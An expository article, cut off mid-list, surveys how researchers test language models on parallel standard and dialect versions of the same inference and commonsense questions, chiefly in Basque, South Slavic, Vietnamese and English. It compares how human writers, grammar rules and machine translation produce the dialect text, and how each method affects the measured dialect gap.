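# Testing language models on parallel dialect versions of the same inference and commonsense questions

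## Dialects, inference tests and the idea of a parallel comparison

A parallel dialect test measures how well a language model handles dialect. Researchers take questions in the standard variety of a language, rewrite them in one or more dialects without changing the meaning or the correct answers, and compare the model's scores on the different versions. The questions usually test either inference (what follows from a sentence) or common sense (what causes what in everyday life). Much of the evidence comes from Basque, a small language with distinct dialects and a recent standard variety. Most of the rest comes from South Slavic languages, Vietnamese and English.

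### Standard varieties and dialects

The standard variety of a language is the codified form that schools teach and publishers print. A dialect is a regional or social variety that differs from the standard in words, grammar, sound or spelling. *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language*, a survey of the field by Joshi, Dabre and colleagues (2024), notes that the term once covered only regional varieties but now includes national varieties and sociolects, the varieties of social groups. Some dialects differ from the standard much more than others. Samvedi, a dialect of Marathi, keeps the standard word order but relaxes the pronunciation of many words, whereas speakers of the Aomori and Okinawan dialects of Japanese may not understand each other at all.

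In 1956 the linguist Eugenio Coseriu divided language variation into three kinds. Diatopic variation is between places, diastratic variation is between social groups, and diaphasic variation is between situations, as when the same person writes a job application and then a text message. *Lost in Variation* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2025) uses this scheme to define its subject as diatopic variation. The kinds are hard to separate in practice, since people tend to use their regional dialect in informal situations.

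Language models learn from text, and people tend to use the standard variety when they write. Schools teach its spelling, editors correct towards it, and many dialects have no agreed spelling of their own. Some dialects are also so small that there is little text to collect. The web page of *dialect copa*, a 2024 competition on South Slavic dialects, mentions micro-dialects that cover only a few square kilometres. In *JSI and WüNLP at the DIALECT-COPA Shared Task*, Ljubešić, Kuzman and colleagues (2024) infer that such dialects can have left no more than traces in the training data of large models. That is probably right, but outsiders cannot check it because they do not know exactly what the training corpora contain. Test sets also favour standard varieties. According to Joshi and colleagues, the standard benchmarks behind performance claims for English consist mainly of Standard American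 English, so a high score on them is little evidence of how well a model handles other Englishes.

### Basque and its standard

About a million people in Spain and France speak Basque. It is a language isolate, with no known relatives, and it varies a great deal for a language with so few speakers. Louis-Lucien Bonaparte counted eight dialects and 25 subdialects in 1869. Koldo Zuazu's 2008 classification, which recent work on language models follows, has five dialects: Western, Central, Navarrese, Navarrese-Lapurdian and Zuberoan. Western Basque is also called Biscayan, after the province of Biscay, and Central Basque is spoken mainly in the neighbouring province of Gipuzkoa.

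Standard Basque dates only from the 1960s, as Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri recount in *A Catalog of Basque Dialectal Resources* (2026). Many linguists feared that so much dialectal diversity put the language at risk, and Koldo Mitxelena proposed a common form based on the Central dialects because they had the most literary prestige and all Basque speakers could understand them. A congress at Arantzazu amended his proposal and adopted it in 1968. The Central dialects are therefore close to the standard, while those at the edges of the territory, including Western, are further from it. If distance from the standard lowers a model's accuracy, Western items should be harder than Central ones.

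A short sentence is enough to show the difference. The catalog's authors give this pair, which means "Mikel has switched off the computer":

- Standard: *Mikelek ordenagailua itzali du.*
- Western: *Mikelek ordenagaillua amatatu dau.*

The verb for switching off is a different word (*itzali*, *amatatu*). The auxiliary verb changes from *du* to *dau*, and the doubled *l* in the word for computer reflects a local pronunciation. Mikel's name, its case ending and the word order stay the same.

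Western Basque, however, has had its own codified written norm since 2001. Bengoetxea and colleagues list news sites that publish in the dialect, as well as some minutes of the Biscayan parliament. They also describe a collection of about 11 million Basque tweets, some of them in dialect. A model's training data may well include some Western Basque, though presumably far less than standard Basque.

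### The questions

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, which is labelled "neutral". *XNLIeu* (Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the three labels with the premise "Yesterday I saw an octopus at the beach." This entails "I was at the beach yesterday" and contradicts "Yesterday I spent the whole day at home." The hypothesis "Octopi are my favourite animals" is neutral, because seeing an octopus doesn't reveal a person's favourite animal. A correct answer may depend on word meaning, tense, a quantifier such as "all" or what a pronoun refers to, which is why researchers treat NLI as a general test of understanding.

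Most NLI items in the dialect tests come from one English corpus, MultiNLI. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They drew premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, government documents, travel guides and fiction. For each premise, a paid worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. This produced 433,000 pairs, split roughly equally among the three labels. Four more workers labelled each pair in the development and test sets, and a majority vote decided the final label. Individual labels matched the final label 88.7% of the time. Because people disagree about some items, a perfect score is not a realistic target for a model.

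Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) extended the task to other languages in *XNLI*. They collected 7,500 new English pairs by the same procedure, hired professionals to translate them into 14 other languages, and copied the English labels across. They chose translation over asking speakers of each language to write new hypotheses because those speakers might have interpreted the instructions slightly differently, and the test sets would then have differed in more than language. Dialect tests use parallel versions for the same reason.

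Translation can change the relation between the two sentences. In one Chinese item, the translator rendered "upright" as "sitting upright", which turned an entailment from "standing" into a contradiction. Such cases seem to be rare. When Conneau and colleagues had two bilingual annotators label 100 items each in English and in French, the annotators chose the original label for 85% of the English items and 83% of the French ones.

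XNLI did not include Basque. Heredia and colleagues added it in 2024 by machine-translating the English development and test items and paying a professional service to correct the output. They named the result XNLIeu, after *eu*, the international code for Basque. They also built a smaller set directly in Basque, using 207 sentences from recent Basque news. Basque speakers helped write three hypotheses for each sentence, giving 621 pairs. Researchers have since used both sets to create dialect versions.

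The second widely used test is COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, which first appeared in English in 2011. Each of its 1,000 questions gives a premise and two alternatives, and the model must pick the more likely cause or effect of the premise. In one item the premise is "All my socks were in the laundry", and the possible effects are "I wore sandals" and "I wore boots". To answer, a reader has to know that people wear socks with boots but can wear sandals without them. NLI questions differ in that the premise itself contains more of the answer.

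Like NLI datasets, COPA has been translated into other languages. Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues (2020) published it in 11 languages as *XCOPA*. Their translators chose the correct alternative in English before translating, then kept it correct in the new language. Other teams made Slovenian, Croatian, Serbian and Macedonian versions, and dialect versions followed. For example, "The man turned on the faucet" is *Moški je odprl pipo* in standard Slovenian but *Dic je adparu pipa* in the dialect of Cerkno.

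A newer kind of test uses five-sentence stories about ordinary objects. The model must tell the plausible stories from the implausible ones, such as one in which George puts a glass in the microwave and only then fills it with water. *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2026) brought this kind of test to Basque.

### The models and their scores

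These experiments use two types of model. An encoder model reads the whole input and outputs a label. The encoder used most often is XLM-RoBERTa, which has learned from text in about a hundred languages. Its large version has 561 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It can do NLI only after fine-tuning, in which researchers show it labelled pairs and adjust its parameters until its outputs match the labels. Basque had no NLI training set, so Heredia and colleagues fine-tuned encoders on the 392,702 training pairs of MultiNLI, using the original English in some runs and a machine translation into Basque in others. For COPA, an encoder scores each alternative together with the premise, and the alternative with the higher score is taken as the answer.

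A generative model, such as those in the GPT, Llama and Gemma families, produces text, and it can attempt a task from instructions alone. In zero-shot prompting the instructions come without solved examples; in few-shot prompting a few solved examples precede the question. (Some papers also write "zero-shot" for an encoder that has trained on English and then faces another language. Bengoetxea and colleagues call that set-up model transfer, which avoids the clash.)

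The language of the examples in a few-shot prompt matters a good deal when testing dialects. In their NLI experiments, Bengoetxea and colleagues gave the models one solved example per label, all in English, even when the question was in Basque. Such examples can teach the task but not the dialect. Ljubešić and colleagues gave ten examples drawn from the dialect wherever they had them, so their models also got a small sample of the dialect.

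Models of both types take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. A common word may be a single token, while an unfamiliar spelling usually breaks into several. A dialect spelling can therefore produce different tokens from the standard spelling, even where a human reader barely notices the change.

The usual score is accuracy, the share of items that a model answers correctly, which should be compared with chance. Blind guessing gets about 33% on NLI, which has three equally common labels, and 50% on COPA. Chance is not always the right baseline, though, because word patterns reveal some NLI answers. In XNLIeu, the Basque word for "no" makes up 1.61% of the words in contradictory hypotheses but only 0.33% in neutral ones, so a model could beat 33% by using negation as a cue, without understanding the premise. The imbalance nearly disappears in the 621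 native pairs, whose writers were told to avoid such cues. Scores can also fall below chance for reasons other than poor reasoning. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, averaged 11% on the four standard South Slavic versions of COPA when Ljubešić and colleagues tested it in 2024, because it often failed to choose either alternative.

### Same question, same answer, different dialect

Suppose an NLI item has the premise "Mikel has switched off the computer" and the hypothesis "The computer is on." The label is contradiction whether the premise uses the standard *itzali du* or the Western *amatatu dau*. A model that gets the standard version right and the Western version wrong has failed to recognize the same meaning in different words, since both versions require the same knowledge about computers.

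This makes the test one of robustness, which Ponti and colleagues define as a model's resilience to linguistic features that are unlikely to have appeared in its training. Dialect forms fit that description well. Machine learning researchers speak of a shift in the input when the test data come from a different source than the training data. Such shifts usually change several things at once. A set of dialect tweets differs from a set of newspaper sentences in topic, length and difficulty as well as in dialect, and any of these differences could lower the score on the tweets. A parallel test aims to change only the dialect. The dialect gap is accuracy on the standard version minus accuracy on the dialect version of the same items, and it estimates how much accuracy the model loses because of the change in dialect.

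A small accuracy gap between dialect versions is a good sign only when accuracy is well above chance. A model that guesses on every item will show almost no gap, because it will score near chance on both versions.

Perfect robustness is also a demanding requirement, and people may not meet it. Bengoetxea and colleagues state that people process their own dialect and the standard language alike, but they do not measure this. The claim is plausible for someone who grew up with the dialect and learned the standard language at school, but much less so for a speaker from the other end of the country. It therefore makes sense to compare models with the first kind of speaker, who reads both versions easily.

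A Western Basque speaker who types as she talks may get a worse answer than a neighbour who asks the same question in standard Basque, and nothing on the screen will show it. She can switch to the standard if she writes it comfortably, but not everyone does. Other software also uses inference, for instance to extract facts from documents or check generated text for invented claims, and its users never see the question the model got wrong. Joshi and colleagues collect cases in which the harm goes beyond a wrong answer, such as hate-speech classifiers that flag African-American English more readily and language models that rate a person's employability differently depending on that person's dialect.

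## How a standard-language test is rewritten in a dialect

Researchers have used native speakers, grammar rules, language models or translation systems to produce the dialect version of a test. They also decide how freely to rephrase, which sentences of an item to change and whether to have anyone check the result. These choices vary so much that a five-point gap between standard and dialect scores may not mean the same thing in two datasets.

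### Speakers who write as they talk

Writers had the most freedom in XNLIvar, the Basque and Spanish NLI dataset used in *Lost in Variation*. Bengoetxea and colleagues started from the 621 native Basque pairs because these sounded more natural than the translated set and were few enough to rewrite by hand. Twelve native speakers each received about 20 short sentences. Seven came from Gipuzkoa, four from Biscay and one from Navarre. All had university degrees and experience with language technology, and eight were linguists.

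The guidelines asked them to rewrite each sentence the way they would say it themselves. They could change words, grammar and spelling. The guidelines included this example, about two dancers who gave a moving performance at the town's pelota court:

- Standard: *Bi dantzari horiek dantza hunkigarria eskaini zuten herriko frontoian.*
- Adapted: *Bi dantsari hoiek dantza emozionantia eskeiñi zuten herriko frontoien.*

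Most of the changes spell out a local pronunciation, as when *dantzari* (dancer) becomes *dantsari*. But *emozionantia*, which resembles the Spanish word, replaces *hunkigarria* (moving), and that choice may reflect informal speech as much as region. The guidelines called for more informal wording as well as dialect features, even though the paper's aim is to study variation between places.

They also suggested *hika*, a familiar form of address in which the Basque verb shows whether the listener is male or female. Of the 298 adaptations, 57 use it. These extra versions, together with ten sentences that four speakers each rewrote, bring the Basque set from 621 pairs to 894. About two thirds of the pairs are Central and just over a quarter are Western. The remaining 7% are Navarrese, all written by one person if the labels follow the speakers' home provinces.

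The counts also suggest that the speakers rewrote only the premises. Each premise in the native set has three hypotheses, and 298 times three is 894. Twelve people rewriting 20 sentences each could have covered the 207 premises and the repeats, but not the 621 hypotheses as well. The paper does not settle this. If the speakers did rewrite only the premises, a model taking this test reads a dialect premise followed by a standard-language hypothesis.

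For Spanish, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, translate the Basque pairs, and then reviewed the translations by hand. Six speakers then adapted the translations to their own dialects: two from Cuba and one each from Ecuador, Uruguay, Andalusia and Tenerife. Some found it hard to add any dialect features, probably because they would already say the standard sentence. The team classed 27% of the Spanish adaptations as rewrites, a category separate from dialect changes, compared with 6% of the Basque ones. The speakers also interpreted the task differently. Those from Ecuador and Uruguay mostly replaced words and kept the standard spelling, while those from Cuba, Andalusia and Tenerife mostly respelled words to match their pronunciation, so that *misma* (same) became *mihma*.

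Bengoetxea and colleagues describe no check of the finished adaptations, and one of their examples shows why a check would help. A standard sentence about being moved ends in *agur honekin* ("with this goodbye"), while the Western version ends in *agur horregaz* ("with that goodbye"). The ending *-gaz* is genuine Western Basque, but the change from "this" to "that" has nothing to do with dialect. It would rarely alter an NLI label, though a larger slip of the same kind could. The researchers also caution that people without a background in language technology might have written differently.

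### One translator per dialect

Most items in XNLIvar appear in only one dialect each, so comparing its Western accuracy with its Central accuracy means comparing results on different questions. In 2026 Bengoetxea and colleagues removed this problem with Parallel XNLIvar, which contains the whole XNLIeu test set, about 5,000 items, in Western, Central and Navarrese-Lapurdian Basque. Because XNLIeu is a translated set, the language in Parallel XNLIvar is less natural than in XNLIvar.

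A different native speaker adapted the test into each dialect, and all three had studied translation. The Central speaker was a 34-year-old woman from the coast of Gipuzkoa, the Navarrese-Lapurdian speaker was a 33-year-old woman from Donibane-Lohizune in France, and the Western speaker was 58. The paper again describes no review by a second speaker.

With a single writer per dialect, nobody can separate the dialect from that person's habits. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another, so *du* and *dau* are one edit apart. The average distance from the standard is 15.56 for the Western sentences, 24.73 for the Central ones and 29.36 for the Navarrese-Lapurdian ones. Central Basque is the basis of the standard, so its sentences should be the closest, and in the 2025 dataset they were closer than the Western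 ones. Bengoetxea and colleagues found that the Central adapter had often rearranged the words, while the Western adapter had mostly kept their order. Both are acceptable because Basque word order is fairly free. The reversed ranking therefore seems to reflect the two adapters' ways of working more than the dialects themselves.

DIALECT-COPA, the data for the 2024 competition on South Slavic dialects, also relies on a few native speakers. Ljubešić, Kuzman and colleagues (2024) published it in three dialects: the Cerkno dialect of Slovenian from Idrija, the Chakavian dialect of Croatian from Žminj, and the Torlak dialect of south-eastern Serbia from Lebane. The translators put the premise and both alternatives into dialect, so only the fixed question about cause or effect remains in the standard language.

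The dialect translators worked from both the English COPA and its version in the nearest standard language, whereas earlier COPA translators had only the English. A translator who sees only "My body cast a shadow over the grass" may choose a different verb from the one in the standard Croatian version, and the two versions then differ for a reason unrelated to dialect. With both texts, the translator can follow the standard wording where the dialect allows it and consult the English where the standard is ambiguous. As a result, the dialect text is probably closer to the standard than free speech would be.

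As in XCOPA, the translators chose the correct answers themselves, so the answers reflect a dialect speaker's judgment. The team published 500 of the 1,000 items in each dialect and shares the other 500 test items only on request, to keep them out of the training data of future models. The other projects do not describe such a precaution.

### Six Vietnamese dialects with two reviewers

*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026) introduced VialectBench, which has the most thorough human checking. It contains 400 items in standard Vietnamese, each rewritten in six dialect groups, for a total of 2,400 rewrites. One group covers the North, one covers the South, and four divide the long central coast, where pronouns and small function words vary most. The four tasks are NLI, recognising emotions, finding an answer in a passage and answering multiple-choice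 questions about a passage.

The team chose the 400 items by searching existing Vietnamese test sets with a list of words that differ between regions, preferring items that contained many of them. This makes good use of a small set, but ordinary Vietnamese text has fewer such words, so a dialect gap measured on VialectBench may be larger than the one a typical user would meet. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their selection over-represents some patterns.

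The writers rewrote only part of each item in dialect: the hypothesis in NLI, the question in passage questions, and the question and options in multiple-choice items. The NLI premises and the passages stayed in standard Vietnamese. For passage questions this resembles real use, since a person might well ask in dialect about a newspaper article. It is less natural for NLI, where a model gets half of every pair in the variety it handles best. DIALECT-COPA rewrites the whole item, so models don't get this help.

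Writers had to report that they were native speakers or long-term residents of the region. They then did a trial round of rewriting, which their peers reviewed. To qualify, a writer needed an average of at least 0.85 out of 1 for naturalness and for following the guidelines, and at least 90% of the trial rewrites had to keep their meaning. Two reviewers then independently judged every rewrite in the main set on three criteria.

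| Criterion | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning | 72.1% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| Authentic dialect | 58.4% | 36.6% | 5.0% |
| Follows the guidelines | 76.2% | 22.3% | 1.5% |

These figures are worrying, given that the writers had passed a test. If 6.5% of the 2,400 rewrites lost their meaning, about 156 items are affected, and a model marked wrong on one of them may have understood it correctly. That is enough to matter, because the average loss that Tran and colleagues report across all models and tasks is under three points. The authenticity scores are easier to excuse, because one group covers Ho Chi Minh City, the south-east and the whole Mekong Delta, and a phrase that is normal in one province can sound odd to somebody from the next.

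Tran and colleagues mention adjudication, in which someone settles disagreements between reviewers, but they do not say whether anyone then repaired the flagged rewrites. The review covered 2,400 rewrites and the published set also contains 2,400, so the team cannot have dropped any without replacing them. It may have left the flagged rewrites in. If it corrected or replaced them, the final set is better than the table suggests.

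The team also checked the rewrites by measuring each text's perplexity with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from 2024. Perplexity is high when a model assigns the words low probability. On average, a rewrite had about twice the perplexity of its original and almost exactly the same length. The ratio was highest, at 3.33, for the central region around Hue. It was 0.93 for the North, whose speech is closest to the standard, so the northern rewrites were slightly more predictable than the originals. This confirms that most of the rewrites are harder for a model to predict, but it is little evidence of their quality, because a typing error or an invented word raises perplexity too.

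### Grammar rules for English

Once built, a rule-based program can rewrite a test in a dialect without a human writer. The largest such program, *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), has rules for 189 grammatical features of English and combines them into 50 dialects. The features come from an electronic atlas in which 87 linguists recorded how English varies around the world. The rules cover at least 80% of the features the atlas lists for each dialect.

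One rule produces the "give passive", a construction common in Colloquial Singapore English. Take the sentence "The boy was scolded by his teacher." A parser, which is software that labels the grammatical role of each word, first identifies the passive verb, its subject and the person after "by". The rule then assembles a new sentence in four steps:

1. Take the subject of the passive: "The boy".
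2. Add the verb "give".
3. Add the person who acts: "his teacher".
4. Add the main verb in its base form: "scold".

The result is "The boy give his teacher scold", which means the same as the original. Other rules are simpler, such as the one that drops the verb ending in "He speaks English" to give "He speak English".

The program applies the rules for a dialect one after another. It uses a feature wherever it fits if the atlas lists it as obligatory in that dialect, 60% of the time if it is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% of the time if it is rare. It never uses a feature that the atlas does not record. Users can change these rates or switch on a single feature to measure how much it alone hurts a model's performance, which no set of human rewrites allows.

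Ziems and colleagues checked the output with 72 speakers of ten dialects, recruited online and screened with a short grammar quiz. The speakers compared about 19,000 pairs of sentences and marked the places where a rule had gone wrong. Of the 92 rules in the published results, 55 produced output that speakers accepted every time, and the worst was right in more than 81% of cases. Twenty-nine of the speakers judged Chicano English, the variety of many Mexican Americans, but only one judged urban African American English.

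Small error rates add up when many rules act on the same sentence. If each rule is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a sentence changed by eight rules has a 0.95⁸, or about 66%, chance of being entirely correct. A similar pattern appeared when the team converted 7,983 questions from CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. In Chicano English, the program changed 1,726 of them, and speakers accepted 82.7% of the changed questions. Indian English has many more features, so the program changed 6,825 questions, and speakers accepted only 66.1%. They then rephrased the faulty questions or removed the errors, producing a corrected test set for each dialect.

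This method has two limits even when every rule works. First, the program changes grammar but leaves almost all vocabulary and spelling alone, because Ziems and colleagues restricted it to dialects that share their words with Standard American English. A Basque counterpart would change the auxiliary *du* to *dau* but would keep *itzali*, where a Western speaker says *amatatu*. Second, the speakers judged whether the sentences were grammatical, not whether the correct answers stayed the same. Ziems and colleagues designed the rules to preserve meaning, and it is safe to assume that most of them do, but these checks do not test that directly.

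### A language model writes Western Basque

Basque has no such rule system, so Bengoetxea and colleagues used a language model to write the dialect version of their test of physical common sense. They started with an Italian set of 356 five-sentence stories, 117 plausible and 239 implausible. Two linguists translated the stories into standard Basque, gave the characters Basque names and avoided dialect-specific words. Latxa 3.1, a 2025 model with extra training on Basque, then converted the standard stories into Western Basque to produce BasPhyCo-west.

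The prompt gave Latxa a worked example and instructions to use Western features and keep the text as close as possible to speech, with non-standard spelling allowed. In this test, an implausible story often contains the same five sentences as its plausible partner in a different order. If Latxa adapted one of those sentences in two ways, the stories would differ in wording as well as in order. The prompt therefore instructed it to list every distinct sentence, adapt each one once and rebuild the stories from the results. The worked example breaks this rule, because "Mikel has answered the messages" ends in the Western auxiliary *dauz* in two of its three stories and in the standard *ditu* in the other.

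Much of the output is good Western Basque. This pair means "Jon has opened the garden gate":

- Standard: *Jonek lorategiko atea ireki du.*
- Latxa's version: *Jonek lorategiko atie zabaldu dau.*

The verb, the ending of the word for "gate" and the auxiliary have all changed, but only the auxiliary change is a simple substitution. Latxa also changed the ending for "with" from the standard *-kin* to the Western *-gaz*, so *aterkiarekin* (with the umbrella) became *aterkixegaz*. For trousers, it used the Western *prakak* instead of the standard *galtzak*.

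A native linguist who inspected the stories also found words that no Basque speaker uses, such as *totame* for *tomate* (tomato) and *mobillora* for *mugikorra* (mobile phone). Latxa sometimes imitated the sound of the dialect with changes that do not occur in it, such as *saga* for *sagar* (apple). There were also grammatical errors. In "The technician has not arrived yet", the subject had the ending *-k*, which does not belong with a verb like "arrive". Bengoetxea and colleagues say that invented words make up a very small part of the data, but they do not count errors of any type. Their conclusion mentions manual post-editing, but their account of the method describes only validation by the linguist, so it is unclear how many of these errors were corrected.

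Bengoetxea and colleagues returned to the question in their 2026 catalog. They first had Latxa produce a second Western version, this time without allowing non-standard spelling. They then randomly paired sentences from the standard version and the two Western versions, drew 180 pairs for each combination of versions, and showed all 540 to two native speakers, one from Oñati and one from Elorrio. For each pair, the speakers chose which sentence was more Western, or answered "both" or "neither". Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

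Neither speaker ever chose a standard sentence as the more Western one. Between Latxa's two versions, they somewhat preferred the one with free spelling. They answered "neither" for some pairs that contained a standard sentence, which means that the supposedly Western sentence had no dialect features either, as with *Koldo esnatu da* (Koldo has woken up). Some disagreements came from the speakers' own ideas of the dialect. For example, only one of them counted *heldu* (arrive) as a Western word. Both also noted errors in the adaptations without being asked.

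This is decent evidence that Latxa's text looks Western to people who speak the dialect, but it doesn't show that the stories kept their meaning. The pairs were random, so the two sentences usually described different events, and the speakers had no original to compare an adaptation with. They could still choose a sentence with a wrong object or an invented noun because of its auxiliary verb.

### Machine translation from English

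Machine translation gives the widest coverage with the least human work. For *DIALECTBENCH*, Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024) gathered existing tests for 281 language varieties but found no NLI data suitable for their comparison. They therefore translated the 5,010 English test items of XNLI with NLLB-200, a translation model that Meta released in 2022. Their data table lists 38 varieties including English, among them nine kinds of Arabic, two of Kurdish and two of written Norwegian, but no Basque dialects. They use "variety" broadly, so the table also groups Galician with Spanish, although most people would call them separate languages.

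Unlike the other routes, this procedure starts from English. NLLB-200 translated the English into standard Arabic and, separately, into Moroccan Arabic, so the two versions can differ in any choice a translator might make, including many unrelated to dialect. A speaker who adapts a standard sentence keeps everything that the dialect shares with the standard.

Translation quality probably varies too, since a system trained on less text in a variety tends to make more errors when writing in it. The varieties with the worst translations are then likely to be those the tested models handle worst, so a low score could reflect poor translation, a weak model, or both. Faisal and colleagues describe no check of the translations by speakers, and they list high-quality comparable data among the things the benchmark still needs. Their NLI scores can roughly indicate where models may have trouble, but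 they are weak evidence about the size of any particular dialect gap.

### When machine-made dialect text is good enough

| Dataset | Who or what writes the dialect text | Amount | Check on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLIvar, Basque part | 12 speakers | 894 pairs | None described |
| Parallel XNLIvar | One translator per dialect | About 5,000 items in each of 3 dialects | None described |
| DIALECT-COPA | Native speakers | 1,000 items in each of 3 dialects | Translators judge the answers |
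| VialectBench | Speakers from each region | 400 items in each of 6 dialects | Two reviewers per rewrite |
| Multi-VALUE | Grammar rules | As much as the user wants | Speakers tested 92 rules |
| BasPhyCo-west | Latxa 3.1 | 356 stories | One linguist, then two speakers |
| DIALECTBENCH, NLI part | NLLB-200 | 5,010 items in each of 37 varieties | None described |

Machine translation can produce far more test items than volunteers can. NLLB-200 produced more than 185,000 in dialects or minority languages. For a dialect with few speakers and no research budget, a machine-made test may be the only option. A program is also consistent across dialects, so one translator's preferences in word order cannot change the ranking. Human text is also a less reliable standard than it may seem. Reviewers rejected one in fifteen Vietnamese rewrites on meaning, and nobody has published a comparable figure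 for the two human-made Basque sets.

The argument against using a model to rewrite a test is that it probably works only for dialects that are well represented in the model's training data. Bengoetxea and colleagues chose Western Basque partly because it is far from the standard, but also because models in early trials already drifted towards Western forms. Latxa could write the dialect because its training data evidently included a good deal of it. For a Basque dialect with hardly any written text, where a test would be most informative, the same method would probably produce standard Basque with a few odd spellings.

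Another problem with BasPhyCo-west is that Latxa generated the Western stories and was later one of the models tested on them. It lost much less accuracy than Llama 3.1 did. The paper attributes this to Latxa's training on Basque, which is plausible, but a model may also do better on its own phrasing. Testing the same two models on a Western version written by people would help to separate the two explanations.

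Machine errors can make the measured dialect gap too large or too small. An invented word such as *totame* widens the gap because it makes an item harder than real dialect would. The gap shrinks when the machine fails to adapt a sentence and leaves it identical to the standard one. In the Chicano English version of CoQA, more than three quarters of the questions did not change, although some may have contained nothing that a Chicano speaker would say differently. Without a count of each type of error, a reader cannot tell which way the measured gap is off.

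A sensible compromise is to let a machine write the first draft and have speakers correct it, as Ziems and colleagues did for CoQA. About two thirds of the altered Indian English questions needed no correction, which saves a lot of time. But editors tend to leave a passable sentence alone even when they would have phrased it differently, so the corrected text will probably be less varied than what XNLIvar's speakers wrote. Corrected text is acceptable for measuring whether particular grammatical features cause errors, but a claim about how well a model serves the people of Biscay justifies the extra effort of having them write the text.

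However a team rewrites the test, it can check the result as Conneau and colleagues checked their French translations, by giving a sample to new readers who do not know the labels. If speakers of the dialect choose the original answers about as often in dialect as in the standard, the rewriting has probably kept the questions intact. A hundred items per dialect would be a start. The papers on the Basque and Vietnamese NLI sets do not describe a check of this kind.

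## What identical content rules out, and what it does not

A parallel test contains the same questions in the dialect and the standard variety, so differences in topic, difficulty, genre, label proportions, or required local knowledge cannot explain a lower score on the dialect version. Any of these could differ if researchers instead collected existing text by dialect speakers or asked speakers to write new questions, although both methods are quicker than adapting an existing test. A parallel test does not rule out differences that a person or program introduces while rewriting the questions.

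### Explanations that separate collections leave open

Differences in topic and genre can confound dialect comparisons in collections of natural text. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) generated parallel conversations in nine national varieties of English. They also tested a model on the International Corpus of English, which contains real speech and writing from several countries. The model had to name the variety of each text, which is a different task from inference but raises the same difficulty. They point out that natural corpora differ in topic, setting, the authors' backgrounds and what people say. A model can recognise a Nigerian text from a mention of the naira, the national currency, without using its grammar.

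Oh and colleagues removed texts with obvious clues of this kind, but genre was harder to equalise. For Australia, India, Ireland, Nigeria and the Philippines, they used transcripts of conversations. The American part of the corpus has only written text, so they used 30 personal letters instead. Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, identified 62.5% of the American items and 11.2% of the Australian ones. Some of that difference probably reflects a tendency to answer "American", which Oh and colleagues saw in many models. Some could also arise because letters read differently from transcribed talk. In a parallel test, a premise from a news report is still about the same news after someone puts it into dialect.

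Difficulty and local knowledge matter most for commonsense questions. *Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025) has 100 questions about everyday life for each of 136 language varieties. Speakers wrote them directly in their own variety, and the organisers encouraged them to include local food, customs and objects. By the organisers' count, all 100 questions in the Spanish of Spain contain something culturally specific, compared with 36 of the 100 Mexican ones. One group supplied 90 questions for Spain by translating a set it had first written in Catalan, much of it about Catalan life. A model that handles both kinds of Spanish equally well might still score lower on the Spain set because it knows less about Catalan festivals. The best models now score 99% on both sets, but if a weaker model scored differently on the two, the gap would be impossible to interpret.

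The sets also seem to differ in difficulty for people. One group wrote the Slovenian, Croatian, Serbian and Macedonian questions, and a colleague then answered each set without seeing the correct answers. Accuracy ranged from 92% in Macedonian to 100% in Croatian. The group reports no human accuracy for its two dialect sets, Cerkno and Chakavian, so if a model does badly on the Chakavian questions, nobody can tell whether the cause is the dialect or the questions themselves.

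The same project later added a parallel set. Its organisers wrote questions in English with as little cultural content as possible, machine-translated them into 131 varieties and had speakers correct the translations. A few South Slavic dialects now have both separately written and parallel questions, so the gaps on the two sets can be compared. Each gap below is the highest score any of the 146 models got on the standard variety minus the highest score any got on the dialect. The models include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from 2026.

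| Dialect (standard variety) | Gap on separately written questions | Gap on parallel questions | Culturally specific questions in the separate sets: dialect, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerkno (Slovenian) | 2 points | 7 points | 20%, 29% |
| Prlekija (Slovenian) | 7 points | 1 point | 43%, 29% |
| Chakavian (Croatian) | 14 points | 8 points | 24%, 8% |
| Torlak in Latin script (Serbian) | 5 points | 0 points | 59%, 5% |

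The separately written questions give a larger gap than the parallel ones for three dialects and a smaller gap for Cerkno. Cerkno is also the only one of the four whose separately written questions have less local content than those in the standard variety. This suggests that local content contributes to the gap on separately written questions, but the evidence is weak because there are only four dialects and about 100 questions per set, and a different model may have produced each best score. The formats also differ, since the parallel questions have four possible answers and the others have two.

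Label proportions matter when a model favours one answer. Tran and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small 2024 model, on the NLI items in VialectBench. It scored exactly 33% in standard Vietnamese and in all six dialects, as a model would if it gave the same label every time. Its dialect gap is zero because every version has the same correct labels. If the team had collected the dialect items separately, and 45% of them happened to have the label the model favoured, it would have scored 45% on them and appeared to understand dialect better than standard Vietnamese.

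### A Basque gap of 11.65 points, taken apart

*Lost in Variation* contains a clear example of what can go wrong without pairing, because Bengoetxea and colleagues tested the same models on three sets of Basque NLI items. One model was the large version of XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder from 2020. In the set-up they call translate-train, they fine-tuned it on the MultiNLI training pairs after machine translation into Basque. It reached these accuracies:

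- 83.42% on XNLIeu, the translated test in standard Basque
- 75.63% on the 621 pairs that Basque speakers wrote in standard Basque
- 71.77% on the dialect version of those same 621 pairs

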